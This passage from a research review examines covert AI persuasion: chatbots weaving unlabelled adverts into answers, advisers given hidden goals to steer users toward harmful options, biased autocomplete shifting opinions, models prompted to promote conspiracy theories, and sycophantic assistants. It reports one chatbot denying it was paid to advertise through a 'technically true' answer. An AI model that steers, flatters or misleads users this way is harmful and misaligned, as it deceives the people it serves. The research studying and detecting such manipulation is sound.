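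Ratings of the chatbot would not have exposed the steering either. Participants rated their overall experience 4.16 on a five-point scale both with the chatbot that used strong persuasion and with the one that used none.

### Adverts woven into ordinary answers

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied adverts in tasks where people are less likely to expect them than when shopping, such as planning meals, writing stories and drafting cover letters. They told 179 participants that the study was about a chatbot's personality. One group used a chatbot without adverts. The other two used a chatbot that worked products into its replies, and one of these groups also saw a small "Sponsored" link below each reply that contained an advert. Some participants in each group used GPT-4o and others used the older GPT-3.5.

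The system inferred each user's interests and personality from the conversation and picked products to match the topic. It mentioned products almost eight times per conversation on average. Depending on the group, between 67% and 88% of participants who received adverts noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant noticed Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. About half of the participants shown the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and only four people clicked it.

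Among people using a GPT-4o chatbot, those who got unlabelled adverts rated it as more credible and helpful than those who got none, partly because the product links looked like references. Labelling the adverts lowered these ratings.

About 18 participants asked the chatbot about the advertising. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise and had misled them with a "technically true" answer. A user who asks an assistant whether it is selling something gets the answer from the source they have begun to doubt.

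Tang and colleagues relied on ratings and on people's own accounts of being influenced, so their experiment provides no measure of steering to compare with the e-book study's. The groups were also small, with about 30 people for each model. But the experiment shows how advertising could reach people who aren't shopping. In one case, the chatbot inserted praise for Canva, a design tool, into a teacher's cover letter as if the applicant had written it, which the participant considered inappropriate.

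A later article, *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026), advises users to look for disclosure labels, unfamiliar brands and sudden changes of tone. This could help against clumsy adverts like the one in the cover letter, but it would do little against subtle persuasion in a bookshop, where there is no label, most of the titles are well known, and the user has asked for recommendations.

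### From one session to many

The e-book experiment took about 11 minutes, and participants had never used that assistant before, so it shows what a model can do without trust built up over time. Salvi and colleagues note that repeated use could strengthen the effect or make people more sceptical. They also tested only cheap books, which are a good stand-in for small, repeated purchases but not for choosing a laptop or a pension.

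Someone who uses an assistant for months has many chances to notice steering, but also to wrongly suspect an honest assistant. If each session carried the same 10.7% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, about 90% of people with an honest assistant would suspect bias at least once in 20 sessions, compared with 96% of those facing subtle persuasion. Real suspicions are not independent, and a user might remember that the same product kept coming up, but having felt suspicious once would be almost no evidence of bias.

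### Advertising in assistants in late 2026

Commercial assistants now carry advertising, though ChatGPT, the main example, keeps adverts separate from its answers. OpenAI began testing them in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published that October, the adverts are available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers have used them. ChatGPT has over 1.2 billion weekly users.

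OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the company's rules for adverts. Only adults on the free plan or the low-cost Go plan see them. The adverts carry a "sponsored" label, sit visually apart from the answer, and may not appear near topics such as health and politics. OpenAI matches them to the subject of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier responses to adverts, but says they do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

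More advert formats have appeared since then. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports a test of adverts that appear while the user waits for ChatGPT to respond. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let users who click on an advert talk to an AI agent sponsored by the advertiser. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model now also helps to select the adverts by interpreting what the user wants over several turns of conversation.

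Tang and Shin note that Microsoft has run adverts in its chatbot, now called Copilot, since 2023, and that Google has experimented with them too. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI tools to choose the adverts they see elsewhere, on Facebook and Instagram.

If OpenAI follows its own rules, ordinary ChatGPT adverts are not covert steering. They resemble the groups in the e-book experiment where sponsored books only came first, which had a small effect. Sponsored Agents are closer to the labelled persuasion group, because a model argues for an openly sponsored product, though the user has chosen to click on an advert and can leave.

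A user cannot easily check that the ordinary answers are independent of advertising. The Next Web's *OpenAI is bringing ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries* notes that OpenAI's privacy commitments are stated principles rather than audited facts. OpenAI's promise about answers also rests on the company's word. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust. That is reassuring about labelled adverts but would be weak evidence that the answers were unbiased, because people steered by a chatbot in the e-book experiment were just as satisfied as those it did not try to persuade.

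## Advisers and writing assistants with a hidden aim

The sponsored e-books were on average no worse than the others, so readers who followed the chatbot probably lost little. Researchers have also tested advisers that secretly promote an option designed to be bad for the user, and writing assistants that secretly favour one side of a political question. Most participants were satisfied with both. An adviser's influence looks like help, and users regard the text that a writing assistant has influenced as their own.

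### Advisers that promote a worse option

Sabour and colleagues recruited 233 people and gave each three hypothetical decisions. Some chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The others decided how to handle low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Each decision came with a description of a person's situation and four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best.

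One of the three bad purchases was a product that didn't exist. It was unusually cheap and available only to pre-order, with few or no reviews. Another had more features than the person needed and cost more than their budget. The third was cheap at first, but its subscription fees eventually pushed the total over budget. The bad ways of handling an emotional problem were avoiding it, venting without reflection, and blaming oneself.

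Participants rated the four options, discussed them with an adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the advisers ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had a profile of the participant's personality. The neutral adviser was instructed to serve the user. The other two had a hidden target, one of the bad options. Under their instructions, they earned 100 points for steering the user to the target, 50 for any other bad option and none for the best one. One of these two also had a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt trips and urgency.

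The final version of the study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the hidden aims raised the odds of preferring the worse option by a factor of roughly five to eight. The shift reached 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones.

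Odds are easy to misread. If 25% of people with a neutral adviser prefer the bad option, the odds are 1 to 3. Five times those odds is 5 to 3, or 62.5% of people, a rise of 37.5 points. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) reported the same result as people choosing bad options "five to eight times more often", which would be impossible starting from 25% because five times 25% is more than 100%.

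Adding the list of tactics did not reliably increase the effect, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because even the adviser without the list had instructions to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before choosing how to influence them. The experiment shows that an operator doesn't need to teach a model how to manipulate people, but not that a slight bias in otherwise ordinary advice would have the same effect.

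### Why "helpful" is a poor alarm

After the experiment, participants said in their own words whether the adviser had been helpful and what they thought of it overall. The researchers then coded the answers.

| Scenarios | Adviser | Called it helpful | Mentioned a possible hidden motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 97.5% | 0% |
| Financial | Hidden aim | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Financial | Hidden aim and tactics | 78.9% | 28.9% |
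| Emotional | Neutral | 87.2% | 2.5% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim | 86.5% | 8.1% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim and tactics | 75.6% | 9.7% |

These percentages imply groups of only 37 to 41 people. In the emotional scenarios, five people with the neutral adviser and five with the adviser that had only a hidden aim didn't call it helpful, so a firm that tracked satisfaction would have seen no difference between the two. Satisfaction was more informative in the financial scenarios, where 1 of 40 people found the neutral adviser unhelpful, compared with 5 of 38 for the adviser with only a hidden aim. But a firm that looked for manipulation only where people rated the adviser unhelpful would still have missed the other 33 people in that second group.

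People judge an adviser's helpfulness by what they can see, such as whether it answered their questions and explained the options clearly. An adviser with a hidden aim can do this well, and probably has to in order to be believed. Successful steering may even raise its helpfulness ratings, since someone convinced that the subscription tracker suits them will be grateful for the recommendation. Ratings collected a year later, after the user had paid the fees, would be a better sign of manipulation.

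Azra Bihorac, who wrote the Nonalgorithmic article, asks what a hospital learns from finding that its clinicians are satisfied with an AI model. Sabour's team didn't test clinicians, but a hospital that had only satisfaction scores would face the same problem.

In the financial scenarios, the list of tactics raised the number of people who mentioned a hidden motive from 5 to 11, without reliably changing more preferences. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an operator who wanted to avoid detection would do better without the tactics. In the emotional scenarios, the three groups made only one, three and four such remarks, too few to show that people noticed anything.

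People can also trust an adviser without doing what it recommends. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Cheung (2026) had participants make a donation decision with real consequences after talking to an AI adviser or another person, or after getting no advice. They judged the AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but donations did not differ between the groups. This comparison could miss an effect if advice led some people to give more and others less. Still, the result is a reason for caution about experiments that measure only what people say they prefer.

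Sabour's participants had no money at stake and were choosing for an imaginary person. The products had no brand names, so participants had little information beyond the descriptions and what the adviser told them. Real buyers know their own needs better and can read reviews or ask friends. However, the e-book experiment found strong steering even though people expected to receive the book they chose, so the effect is unlikely to be just a product of hypothetical choices.

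Because the researchers designed the options, their results can show that the steering did harm, at least in theory. The harm is clearest for the purchases, because nobody benefits from buying a product that doesn't exist. It is less clear for the emotional problems, where the researchers relied on studies of coping to decide which option was best. Some participants also moved towards a worse option after talking to the neutral adviser, so only the difference between the groups measures the steering effect.

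### Autocomplete with an opinion

A writing assistant can influence people without recommending anything. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and her colleagues tested this with 2,582 people in two experiments, reported in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

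In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote without help. A second group used a word processor in which GPT-3.5 suggested how to continue, about 24 words at a time, and they could accept a suggestion by pressing tab. The researchers had programmed the suggestions to favour testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, but got no suggestions while they wrote. Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion of standardized testing in a survey that included unrelated topics to disguise its purpose.

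Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example of how closely the suggestions fitted into people's own sentences. When a participant writing about the death penalty typed "In my view," the assistant continued the sentence by saying that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

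On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the biased suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than people who wrote alone. That average could mean that nearly half of the writers moved one step, such as from "not sure" to leaning towards yes. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

The second experiment used the newer GPT-4 and tested 1,097 people on four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The assistant leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. The researchers had asked participants for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person moved. Those who used the biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group didn't shift. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (AIhub, 2023) describes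 an earlier study, from 2023, in which some of the same researchers examined how opinionated writing assistants affect users' views.

About three-quarters of the people who received AI suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Most also disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. The remaining quarter did not necessarily notice the bias, since some may have found the suggestions unreasonable for other reasons. We also can't calculate d′ without answers from people who used an unbiased assistant.

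The suggestions may have seemed more balanced than they were because people judged them after writing, when their own opinions had already moved towards the assistant's. Someone who has just become more favourable to testing will probably see less bias in arguments for it.

### Believing what one has helped to write

Williams-Ceci's team expected this effect because older research had found that changing what people write can change what they think. For example, a teacher who doubts standardized tests might come to view them more favourably after letting the assistant finish two sentences that support the tests.

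- Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of acting against one's own views. The teacher notices that the essay is more positive than she is, and reduces the discomfort by reporting a more positive opinion.
- According to self-perception theory, people partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. The teacher isn't sure what she thinks, so she treats her essay as evidence, much as she would if a friend had written it.
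- In biased scanning, writing directs attention to one side of a question. The teacher has spent ten minutes thinking about the advantages of tests, so these come to mind first when she answers the survey.

In the first experiment, about 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its suggestions, yet their attitudes also appeared to shift. Biased scanning explains this most easily, because reading the suggestions is enough to shift people's attention. The other two explanations could still apply if the suggestions led people to write more favourable essays in their own words.

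This evidence is weaker than the main result because people chose whether to accept suggestions. Perhaps those who already liked testing had plenty to say and didn't need help. They would then have looked more favourable to testing than the control group without having changed their minds.

The comparison with the list suggests that the arguments alone don't account for the whole effect. But the timing also differs. People read a list once, before they start writing, and can skim it, whereas autocomplete suggestions appear while they are deciding what to say next. Researchers could separate the effect of timing from the effect of inserting the text by showing suggestions at the same moments without letting anyone insert them. It is plausible that people come to believe what they have helped to write, but these results don't establish that, and Williams-Ceci says her experiments were not designed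 to identify the mechanism.

### Warnings before and after writing

The researchers expected people to resist the suggestions better once they knew about the bias. In the second experiment, they warned some participants before the writing task and told others immediately afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift in attitudes. This surprised Williams-Ceci because similar measures had worked against misinformation.

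One possible reason is that people who know about a bias still don't know how far to correct for it, as also happens when advisers disclose a conflict of interest. The argument that the death penalty is cruel and unusual punishment is serious whoever makes it, and a warning doesn't include the arguments that the assistant left out. People told about the bias afterwards would also have to work out what they would have thought without the assistant.

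Warnings have reduced AI's influence in other experiments, including Orchinik and Rand's on political persuasion, so this failure doesn't show that warnings are useless in general. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning needs to appear next to each biased suggestion. Her colleague Mor Naaman protects himself by writing down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help, so that "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine".

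### A persuader that seems collaborative

People can be misled about an assistant's aim even when it argues quite openly. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a language model. The model had hidden instructions to argue either for or against the theory. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against.

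Participants rated the promoting model 0.83 and the debunking model 0.41 on a scale from −2 (adversarial) to 2 (collaborative). They also thought the promoting model made better arguments and gave them more new information. The researchers suggest that people had picked theories they found partly credible, so the promoting model was agreeing with them and the debunking model was contradicting them. If so, an assistant can seem collaborative simply because it tells people what they were already inclined to believe.

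Participants considered the two models about equally biased. This is fair in a sense, because both were told to argue for one side. But both average scores were near the midpoint between "unbiased" and "biased", so participants overall saw little bias in either.

The standard version of GPT-4o was almost as effective at promoting conspiracy theories, raising belief by 11.9 points. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, the share of clearly false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the increase in belief shrank to about 4.6 points. Even when largely accurate, the model could still move people towards theories that were nearly all false. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

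Unlike the people whom Williams-Ceci's team told about the bias, these participants changed their minds again after a second AI conversation, in which they learned that the model had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. A specific rebuttal may work better than a general statement that an assistant is biased. But an assistant that steers people by choosing among true arguments makes few false claims to rebut.

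### Seeing a neutral reply next to the manipulative one

Some manipulative replies are much easier to recognise than others. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about eleven pairs of chatbot replies. In each pair, one reply was neutral and the other used a manipulative pattern. Without telling participants this, the researchers asked them whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

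In one scenario, a user asks what colour of light would help them fall asleep. The manipulative reply answers the question and then lists night lights with their prices. Of the 34 participants, 31 recognised this as manipulation. Only 17 recognised excessive flattery, and 19 recognised a needlessly long reply.

Participants quickly objected when a chatbot broke an obvious rule, for example by claiming to be a licensed counsellor or asking intrusive questions. They more often missed manipulation that resembled ordinary politeness. In one scenario, the chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication, and one participant found the reply "heart-warming". People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly were not clearly better at recognising manipulation. A few participants preferred replies they knew were manipulative, because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining.

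These figures probably overstate what users would notice on their own. The participants could compare each manipulative reply with a neutral one, which someone using a single assistant can't do. After the first scenario, they also knew that the interviewer would ask about manipulation again. The study doesn't report how often they called the neutral replies manipulative, so some of the recognition may have been general suspicion. The night lights also stood out because the user hadn't asked about products.

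### What the user could notice

Advice at least contains a recommendation, which the user can write down, show to someone else or compare with what they originally wanted. Sabour's participants could have caught the subscription tracker by adding up its fees and checking them against the budget, but an adviser that seemed helpful gave them little reason to do so.

Autocomplete gives the user less to check than an adviser does. The user doesn't ask for advice, so there is no recommendation to compare with a second opinion. A record of accepted suggestions would show which words came from the assistant, but it would be blank for people who accepted none and whose opinions still seemed to shift. The best evidence would be a record of the user's opinion from before they started writing, but few people keep one.

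People can also come to feel that an adviser's words are their own. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of what causes what, analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible methods the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that method, and the specialists didn't know about the coin flip. They chose the favoured method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

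Afterwards, the specialists remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But when they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Asking them whether the agent had influenced them would probably have revealed little.

Following the agent was not a mistake, because both methods were defensible and a specialist with no strong preference may reasonably accept a good argument for either. But this also means the agent could steer the choice without giving bad advice, like the assistant in the invented shopping example, which can steer every choice among five comparable products.

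None of these experiments tested an assistant that people had trusted for months. Sabour's took about an hour, and Williams-Ceci's measured only short-term effects. Sabour and colleagues found a hint that people in the emotional scenarios became more likely to shift towards a bad option as they worked through the three problems. They suggest that people's initial reluctance to take an AI's advice may fade, but the result could also be due to chance or tiredness.

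## Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly

In a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) found that a chatbot that argued covertly about politics barely changed people's views. A chatbot that people use for weeks has more chances to influence them than one they use in an hour-long experiment, but to persuade them about politics without being obvious, it has to wait for the subject to come up.

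For eight weeks, one group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. If the policy had been rent control, for example, the chatbot would have argued against it to supporters and for it to opponents. Another group used an unmodified chatbot. The remaining participants did too, but then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

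The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If attitudes follow a bell curve, eight weeks of covert argument would move someone with average views past about 1% of the other participants, and the open conversation would move them past about 14%.

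If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people. Chance alone would then typically produce a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations between two groups, so the true covert effect could easily be zero. It could also be as large as about 0.12, which is only a third of the effect of one open conversation. These limits are rough, and accounting for people's earlier views would narrow them. For comparison, the invented shopper whose choices shift by one percentage point a week would have moved 8 points in eight weeks.

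Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This seems right for most political topics, since someone who opens an assistant to fix a spreadsheet is unlikely to sit through a debate about rent control. The argument is much weaker for shopping, where users ask the assistant what is good about a product.

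The abstract doesn't report how many times the policy came up or whether anyone noticed what the chatbot was doing, so several explanations of the small effect remain possible.

### Why so little changed

The simplest explanation is that most people hardly encountered the covert arguments. Kalla's average presumably includes participants who never mentioned the policy. If only one in five mentioned it, an average shift of 0.034 would mean a shift of 0.17 among them, about half the effect of the open conversation. If everyone discussed the policy every week, the same average would mean people read many arguments and ignored nearly all of them.

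Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. An assistant already has its users' attention, though seldom for economic policy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds strong persuasion in studies but no evidence of it in the real world. That absence is weaker evidence against covert steering than against open campaigning, because successful covert steering would leave few traces.

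Kalla's own results count against the explanation that people simply resist political arguments, because the open conversation moved the same kind of people on the same policy. Such effects can also last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of AI conversations about British political issues remained a month later. If the effect of Kalla's open conversation faded to 40% of its original size, it would still be about four times as large as the covert chatbot's. A narrower explanation is harder to dismiss. People may listen to a political argument when they have agreed to have one, but resent or skip the same argument when it turns up in an answer about something else.

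The covert arguments may also have been weak. A chatbot that has to seem helpful has little room to argue about rent control in an answer about moving house, and the amount of information it gives appears to affect how persuasive it is. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, mainly because it could supply more information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model persuaded people when told to argue for a side, but that its ordinary informational answers had no detectable effect. A covert persuader that stays close to ordinary answers might therefore have very little effect.

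Secrecy itself probably didn't make the arguments weak. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested several versions of an AI that argues people out of conspiracy theories. Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, and neither did roughly halving its replies to 588 words per conversation. Only forbidding it to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments made a clear difference. The length result is slightly at odds with Hackenburg and colleagues' explanation, but even 588 words of focused argument is far more than a chatbot could slip into an answer about moving house.

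This also means Kalla's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the aim. The open conversation was about the policy from the start, while the covert chatbot had to wait for an opportunity to make its arguments. To isolate secrecy, a researcher would need to give two groups the same arguments equally often and tell only one group that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

Finally, people may generally resist slow persuasion. Participants may have read many good arguments from the chatbot without changing their minds because they already had reasons for their views, heard other opinions from friends and the news, or gave little weight to a chatbot on such questions. This is the most reassuring explanation, but it needs evidence that participants saw the arguments often.

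### When the user asks for a recommendation

The explanations lead to different predictions about choices where people ask the assistant what to do. The predictions below are inferences from the explanations, not results of the experiment.

| Explanation | Products | Money | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little exposure | Larger effects, because people who shop with an assistant ask it often | Larger effects for people who discuss their finances regularly | Larger effects for people managing a long-term condition |
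| Resistance to political arguments | Larger effects | Larger effects, except perhaps on taxes and benefits | Larger effects, except on politically charged questions such as vaccination |
| Weak covert arguments | Larger effects, because a recommendation has room for arguments | Larger effects, especially when the user wants a detailed explanation | Larger effects when the user asks for a comparison of treatments |
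| General robustness | Small effects, at least for products people know | Small effects where people already have a plan | Small effects where a doctor has already advised them |

Of the explanations, only general robustness predicts that the effect would also be small for requested recommendations. The single-session experiments favour the others, since even the subtle version of the e-book chatbot moved choices about 21 points above the baseline. Herdagdelen and colleagues also found that specialists usually followed the method their AI agent favoured. But the people in these studies were making new choices. Someone who has bought the same coffee twenty times may be as hard to persuade as someone with a settled opinion on economic policy, and may also be able to taste the difference between coffees.

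Measuring attitudes also doesn't fully capture influence on what people buy. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) ran an experiment with about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. Most asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended spending less. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged.

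That experiment showed that advice can change what people do with their money without teaching them much or changing how they explain the economy. Nobody hid anything in it, so it isn't evidence about covert steering, but a trial of slow manipulation that only measured opinions could miss a similar change in what people bought.

### How trust grows over days and weeks

Other longitudinal experiments have found that people's relationship with an assistant changes within days, even when nobody is trying to change their views. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long survey the person had filled in beforehand, and the third received no personal information.

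After each session, participants felt closer to the chatbot, rated it as more competent and useful, and reported deeper and more intimate conversations. Personalisation explained little of this, because closeness grew about equally in all three groups, including the one whose chatbot kept no memory from one day to the next. Some evidence suggested that people's sharing of personal details increased faster with the chatbot that remembered them.

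Personalisation made people less willing to take advice at first, with both personalised groups reporting lower uptake than the others after one session. Uptake then rose in every group, and the survey group partly caught up. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may feel intrusive. An operator who wanted to build trust might therefore do better to delay showing what the assistant knows.

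By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. But every group used a chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the change over five days came from using it rather than from thinking about relationships all week or answering the same questions repeatedly. The results also cover only people who completed all five sessions, and those who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to drop out.

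*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of sycophantic AI, defined as AI that actively affirms the user's views and reasoning. The 1,364 participants were assigned either no AI or 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. The topics included questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

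The gap between participants' willingness to seek advice from the AI and from people close to them was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. The sycophantic group also felt better understood by the AI as the weeks went on, although it remembered nothing between conversations, and they reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), but they spent no less time with other people.

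Agreement of this kind isn't necessarily covert steering, because the AI may have no aim beyond pleasing the user. But it could make steering harder to detect. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people who had just discussed a personal problem with the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had talked about it enough. The experiment measured only how they felt about talking further, not whether they did. But if such users bring fewer problems to their friends, the friends have fewer chances to question the AI's advice. That would be a mild version of what happened to Martin Markowitz, whose psychiatrist came between him and his sister.

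People may also choose a sycophantic assistant for themselves. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with about a third expected by chance. They were especially likely to say it understood them best. The share who said their chosen AI gave the most useful advice did not differ reliably between the styles.

A month of daily chatbot use can change whom people would turn to with personal issues. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI on a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately,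 with a human.

| Daily topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

These preferences hardly changed among people who discussed non-personal topics, so using ChatGPT every day didn't shift them by itself. The free-choice group is the closest to ordinary use, and its members became more willing to confide in an AI without anyone telling them to. Their willingness to choose a human fell, but not clearly more than in the non-personal group. These results reflect whom people said they would prefer, not whom they actually turned to. The researchers excluded more than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, many of them for missing sessions or surveys, so the results may describe unusually willing users.

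In the same paper, a single five-minute conversation produced a larger difference than the month of daily use. Immediately afterwards, 70.1% of people who had talked to an AI about an emotional experience said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human stranger. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the month-long trial didn't specify a stranger as the human alternative. Still, a measurement taken just after a conversation may exaggerate how much people will change over weeks. This may also be true of Kalla's open conversation if he measured its effect straight away.

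These studies suggest that trust can grow quickly, but they don't show whether users stop noticing steering as it grows, because none of the assistants was trying to move people towards a hidden product or policy. Kalla's participants presumably also got used to their chatbot over eight weeks. If they came to trust it more, that trust did not make its covert political arguments very effective.

### Simulated users who gave in

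Language models played the users in one experiment that appears to show that people become easier to manipulate as a conversation goes on. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (2025), Pi, Becker and Bettison gave these simulated users short invented personalities and eight kinds of decision to face, from choosing lunch to reporting misconduct at work. A malicious assistant tried to lead them to a choice that contradicted their own goals.

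In the short version, the simulated user stated an initial preference, received one recommendation and responded. In the longer version, the assistant then had one more turn to adjust its recommendation. When the assistant could plan its strategy in advance, the extra turn raised acceptance from 14.7% to 35.8%. Without planning, acceptance rose from 2.1% to 5.6%. Some plans resembled slow manipulation. The assistant would first agree with the user, then stress the risks of their preferred option and gradually introduce another.

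However, one extra turn is very different from weeks of use. It may also have raised acceptance without making the simulated users more vulnerable. They could accept the recommendation, reject it or ask for more information, and those who asked for more information could accept afterwards only in the longer version.

Pi and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users don't fully capture human thinking or emotions, and chose them partly to avoid exposing real people to harmful manipulation. The differences matter especially for slow manipulation. A simulated user can't lose money or regret a purchase, and has no friends or family to ask why it changed its mind. It doesn't build up trust over months or forget last week's advice. Language models also tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, so a model playing a user may give in because of its training, even when a person wouldn't.

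Such simulations are useful for finding tactics that might work and for testing software meant to detect manipulation, because researchers can run thousands of conversations cheaply. But they can't show how susceptible people are, or how that changes over time. Kalla's experiment is much better evidence on that question because it used real people. Those who got the covert chatbot hardly changed their views.

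### What the eight weeks say about noticing

Kalla's experiment is good evidence that an assistant can't change political views much over a couple of months by arguing whenever the subject comes up. It doesn't rule out a small effect that keeps growing for years. Even a shift of one percentage point could matter in a close election if millions of people used the same assistant and it pushed them all the same way. Kalla's chatbot instead pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions.

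Whether we can learn anything about detection from the experiment depends on what else Kalla measured. If he asked every group whether the chatbot had tried to influence them, the share of people with an unmodified chatbot who said yes would be the false-alarm rate, and we could calculate sensitivity (d′). If 30% of the covert group and 10% of the unmodified group said yes, d′ would be about 0.8, and some participants may have resisted the arguments because they noticed them. If 10% of both groups said yes, the interpretation would depend on how often the policy came up. If it came up every week, people would have resisted steady persuasion without noticing it, much as Carla kept buying her sister's coffee. If it came up once or never, most participants would have had almost nothing to notice.

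## Whether warnings and independent monitors help

People may not notice covert steering on their own, but a firm or regulator can warn them before they start, or a second program can watch the conversation and alert them as it happens. Both have helped in recent experiments, sometimes a great deal. But each experiment lasted a single session, and most of the assistants pushed harder than a slow manipulator would need to.

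### What forewarning does

Psychologists have tested warnings about persuasion since the early 1960s. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled experiments in which researchers warned people they were about to hear a case against their own view. In 17 studies that measured opinions after the appeal, warned people moved 0.38 standard deviations less toward the persuader's position than unwarned people. But the warnings protected people only partially, since in seven studies, people who received both a warning and an appeal still ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to that position than people who received neither.

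A warning can also backfire. In 20 studies that measured opinions after the warning but before the appeal, people had moved 0.37 standard deviations towards the position they expected to hear, and they moved furthest when they expected an expert. Wood and Quinn think people who expect to lose an argument feel gullible, and that agreeing early lets them feel nobody changed their mind. These shifts largely disappeared when researchers cancelled the appeal, and generally didn't last once people had heard it. A warning would therefore do this harm mainly to someone who acted before getting the advice.

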